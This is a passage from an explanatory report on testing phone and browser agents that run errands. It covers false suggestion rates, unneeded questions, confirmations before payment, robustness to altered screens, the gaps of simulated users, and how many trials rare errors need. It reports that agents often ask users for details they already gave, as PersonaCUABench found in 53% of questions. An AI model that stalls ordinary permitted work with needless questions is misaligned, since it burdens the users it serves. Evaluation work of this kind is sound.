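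In *Perceive Before Reasoning*, Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false triggers on the same test with their Pre-Reasoning Perception Framework. A small model first estimates the probability that a suggestion is warranted. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent makes no suggestion. Otherwise, a model about 90 times larger works out what to suggest, and it can still return no suggestion.

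| Agent | Success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.4% | 39.2% |
| o1 | 17.0% | 14.1% |
| Kong and colleagues' trained 7B model | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| The 7B model, trained to reason in writing first | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.7% | 23.8% |
| Newer 9B model with the same kind of training | 34.6% | 13.5% |
| Pre-Reasoning Perception Framework | 41.2% | 7.2% |

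An agent that never suggests anything has a false trigger rate of zero, so the rate means little without the success rate. When Kong and colleagues trained their model to write out its reasoning first, it made far fewer false suggestions but succeeded less than half as often.

Ding and colleagues' framework had twice the success rate of the 7B model and half the false triggers, but much of the gain in success came from a newer underlying model. Compared with that newer model given ordinary training, the framework succeeded about 7 percentage points more often and still had roughly half the false triggers.

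The system's false trigger rate was 1.8% with written descriptions and 18% with screenshots. In 35% of the screenshot cases, it stayed silent when it should have made a suggestion. The screenshot figures are more relevant to a GUI agent that reads the screen. These were unprompted suggestions, but a tester can count unneeded questions during an errand in the same way.

### Four sets of test tasks

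A tester should start with *ordinary tasks*, whose instructions leave nothing out, such as "Order the medium-spicy set meal for four from Thai Garden, to my home, for up to $60." The agent should ask only for confirmation before payment and for the user to take over if a security code is needed. Any other request is over-soliciting. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of computer-use agents, classified 609 questions from all the models it tested. Only 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% were unrelated to the requirements. Some of the 53% may have been sensible confirmations, so a tester should count confirmation and clarification requests separately.

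The tester should also repeat these tasks whenever the model changes. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask when an answer could materially change the result, and may therefore stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption.

Each task in the second set has *a missing preference*. The tester removes one detail, such as the spice level, from an ordinary task and checks whether the agent asks for it. Trinh and colleagues confirm that the question is necessary by requiring that models that can't ask pass no more than 5% of the time. They confirm that the task is otherwise feasible by requiring that at least one model pass close to 90% of the time when given all the details. Ning and colleagues also guard against lucky guesses by choosing, where possible, an answer that differs from the app's default. In one of their tasks, an agent booked a round trip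 on whatever dates the app had filled in.

The agent has to work in the app during this test, because many gaps appear only there. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% from the instructions alone. If a phone test gives the agent only the instruction "order dinner for four", testers can't tell whether it would ask about a $63 cart.

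Tasks in the third set end in *a costly final step*. The tester uses accounts that can't charge anyone and checks whether the agent asks before paying, and whether the amount and address in its request match the checkout page. Some tasks should include a "Continue" button that only opens a summary, so the tester can see whether the agent asks there unnecessarily.

In 2025, OpenAI ran its Operator browser agent without safeguards on 100 typical tasks. It made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, five of them severe or hard to reverse, including a wrong item in a food delivery. With safeguards, Operator asked for 92% of the needed confirmations in a test of 607 tasks, and OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That estimate seems to assume that users catch nearly every mistake. If they caught half, confirmations would cut the risk by only about 46%. Operator's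 successor asked for 91% of needed confirmations overall and 100% of those before financial transactions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The table with these results has no figure for unneeded requests, so we can't tell from it how often the agent interrupted users unnecessarily.

The tester should also change the total or the delivery time shortly before checkout. In one *EnvOS* test, a clinic's location changed while the agent was booking an appointment. The agent read the updated page before choosing in all seven successful runs, but not in the one failed run. The phone test's log should therefore record whether the agent reread the checkout page before asking for approval.

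The fourth set has *altered or unexpected screens*. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) took 116 phone tasks from an existing benchmark and made one of 24 changes to each, leaving the task's goal the same. Some changes altered the display, such as by enlarging the text or switching to a landscape layout. Others delayed or dropped the agent's taps, or interrupted it with advertisements, permission dialogs and notifications.

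Liu and colleagues report that task completion rates for eight open-source agents were 13 to 36 percentage points lower with the changes. For two of the agents, they took the score on normal screens from an earlier paper. The six they ran on both versions dropped by 13 to 25 points, and the best of these fell from 68% to 43%.

The agents failed in four main ways. Some kept tapping where a button used to be, and others carried on as if a tap had worked when it hadn't. Some treated an interruption as part of the task, like the agent that followed a security pop-up into the phone's settings when it should have been recording audio. Others closed the interruption but then lost track of the task. Liu and colleagues had a model check for these problems before each action, which reduced one agent's failures from 60 to 50 on the altered screens and from 44 to 35 on normal ones.

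Each agent attempted each altered task only once, so the results for single changes are weak evidence. A message notification cut average success from 73% to 13%, but apparently on only five tasks. One agent did better in dark mode than in the normal colors.

*AndroidReality* scores only whether the agent completes the task. To test whether the agent asks at the right times, the designer also has to specify the right response to each change. The agent should close an advertisement without asking, ask before granting access to the microphone, and let the user take over at a login page.

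### What simulated users and annotators leave out

Most tests of this kind use a simulated user, an AI model that answers the agent's questions from a profile. It replies immediately, answers the hundredth question as carefully as the first, and loses nothing if the agent makes a mistake. Such a test can show whether the agent asks for the right information, but not how much a question burdens a real person or how many mistakes that person would catch.

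Simulated users also make conversations too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of the simulated customer in 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, and more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8%. The models volunteered more information than people did and complained less. 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. A prompt designed to make one simulator more lifelike brought some of its habits closer to people's but lowered its overall similarity score.

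In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Compared with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated users made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

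Both studies used text conversations. In phone tests, a simulated user can err in the other direction, by volunteering less than a real user would. Ning and colleagues told their simulated user to answer only what the agent asked, but a real user asked about spice might add that one guest can't eat nuts.

Simulated users are still useful for comparing many versions of an agent cheaply. Zhou and colleagues recommend repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people in place of the simulated users, and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order.

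Annotators' labels have a related weakness, because annotators judge whether a question is needed without being interrupted by it. A majority vote also hides disagreement. If two of three annotators would let the agent pick the restaurant, a question about it is labeled unneeded, even for users who agree with the third. *iPrefBench* counts every detail that only the user knows equally, whether it is a dipping sauce or an allergy. A tester can correct for this by assigning each missing detail its own loss and comparing agents by loss per task.

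### A trial with real users and planted errors

To measure the catch rate, a designer needs people who use the agent for their own errands, on their own phones and with their own money. The trial should last long enough for the novelty to wear off, as the three-week trial with students did.

Suppose 60 people each use the agent for one errand a day for three weeks. Once a week, the software changes a detail in a confirmation request, such as showing the office address instead of the home address. If the user approves it, software outside the agent restores the correct detail before placing the order. The planted errors should never involve allergies, bank transfers or messages to other people. Participants agree beforehand to receive some harmless errors and learn afterwards which ones they were.

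This gives 180 planted errors. If users catch 90 of them, the catch rate is 50%, plus or minus about 7 percentage points. The true margin is somewhat wider, because three errors come from each person. With 60 errors a week, the trial could probably detect a 20-point fall in the catch rate between the first week and the third.

The result will probably be too high because participants know that errors are coming and one request in seven is wrong, a much higher rate than a reliable agent would produce. Planting only one error per person would be more realistic, but it would widen the margin of error to about 13 points.

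The designer should also record how often people refuse correct requests, how long they take to answer, and whether they turn requests off. Randomly giving half the participants an agent that asks more often would show how much the extra requests lower the catch rate.

### How many trials a rare error needs

The 90% in the worked example rests on only ten tasks that needed a question. With nine successes out of ten, the true share could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%. Narrowing the margin to 6 points either way takes about 100 such tasks. If only one ordinary task in ten needs a question, the tester would have to run about 1,000 ordinary tasks to get that many, so it is more efficient to write tasks with missing details on purpose.

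Testing for serious mistakes takes more trials because these mistakes should be rare. If an agent completes 300 independent trials without making an unauthorized payment, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level, by the earlier formula for a clean record. One failure in the 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

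The trials also have to resemble the agent's real work. Running the same order 300 times in one delivery app reveals little about another app. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. But dividing the 300 trials equally among ten apps leaves only 30 for each, and 30 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5% in that app.
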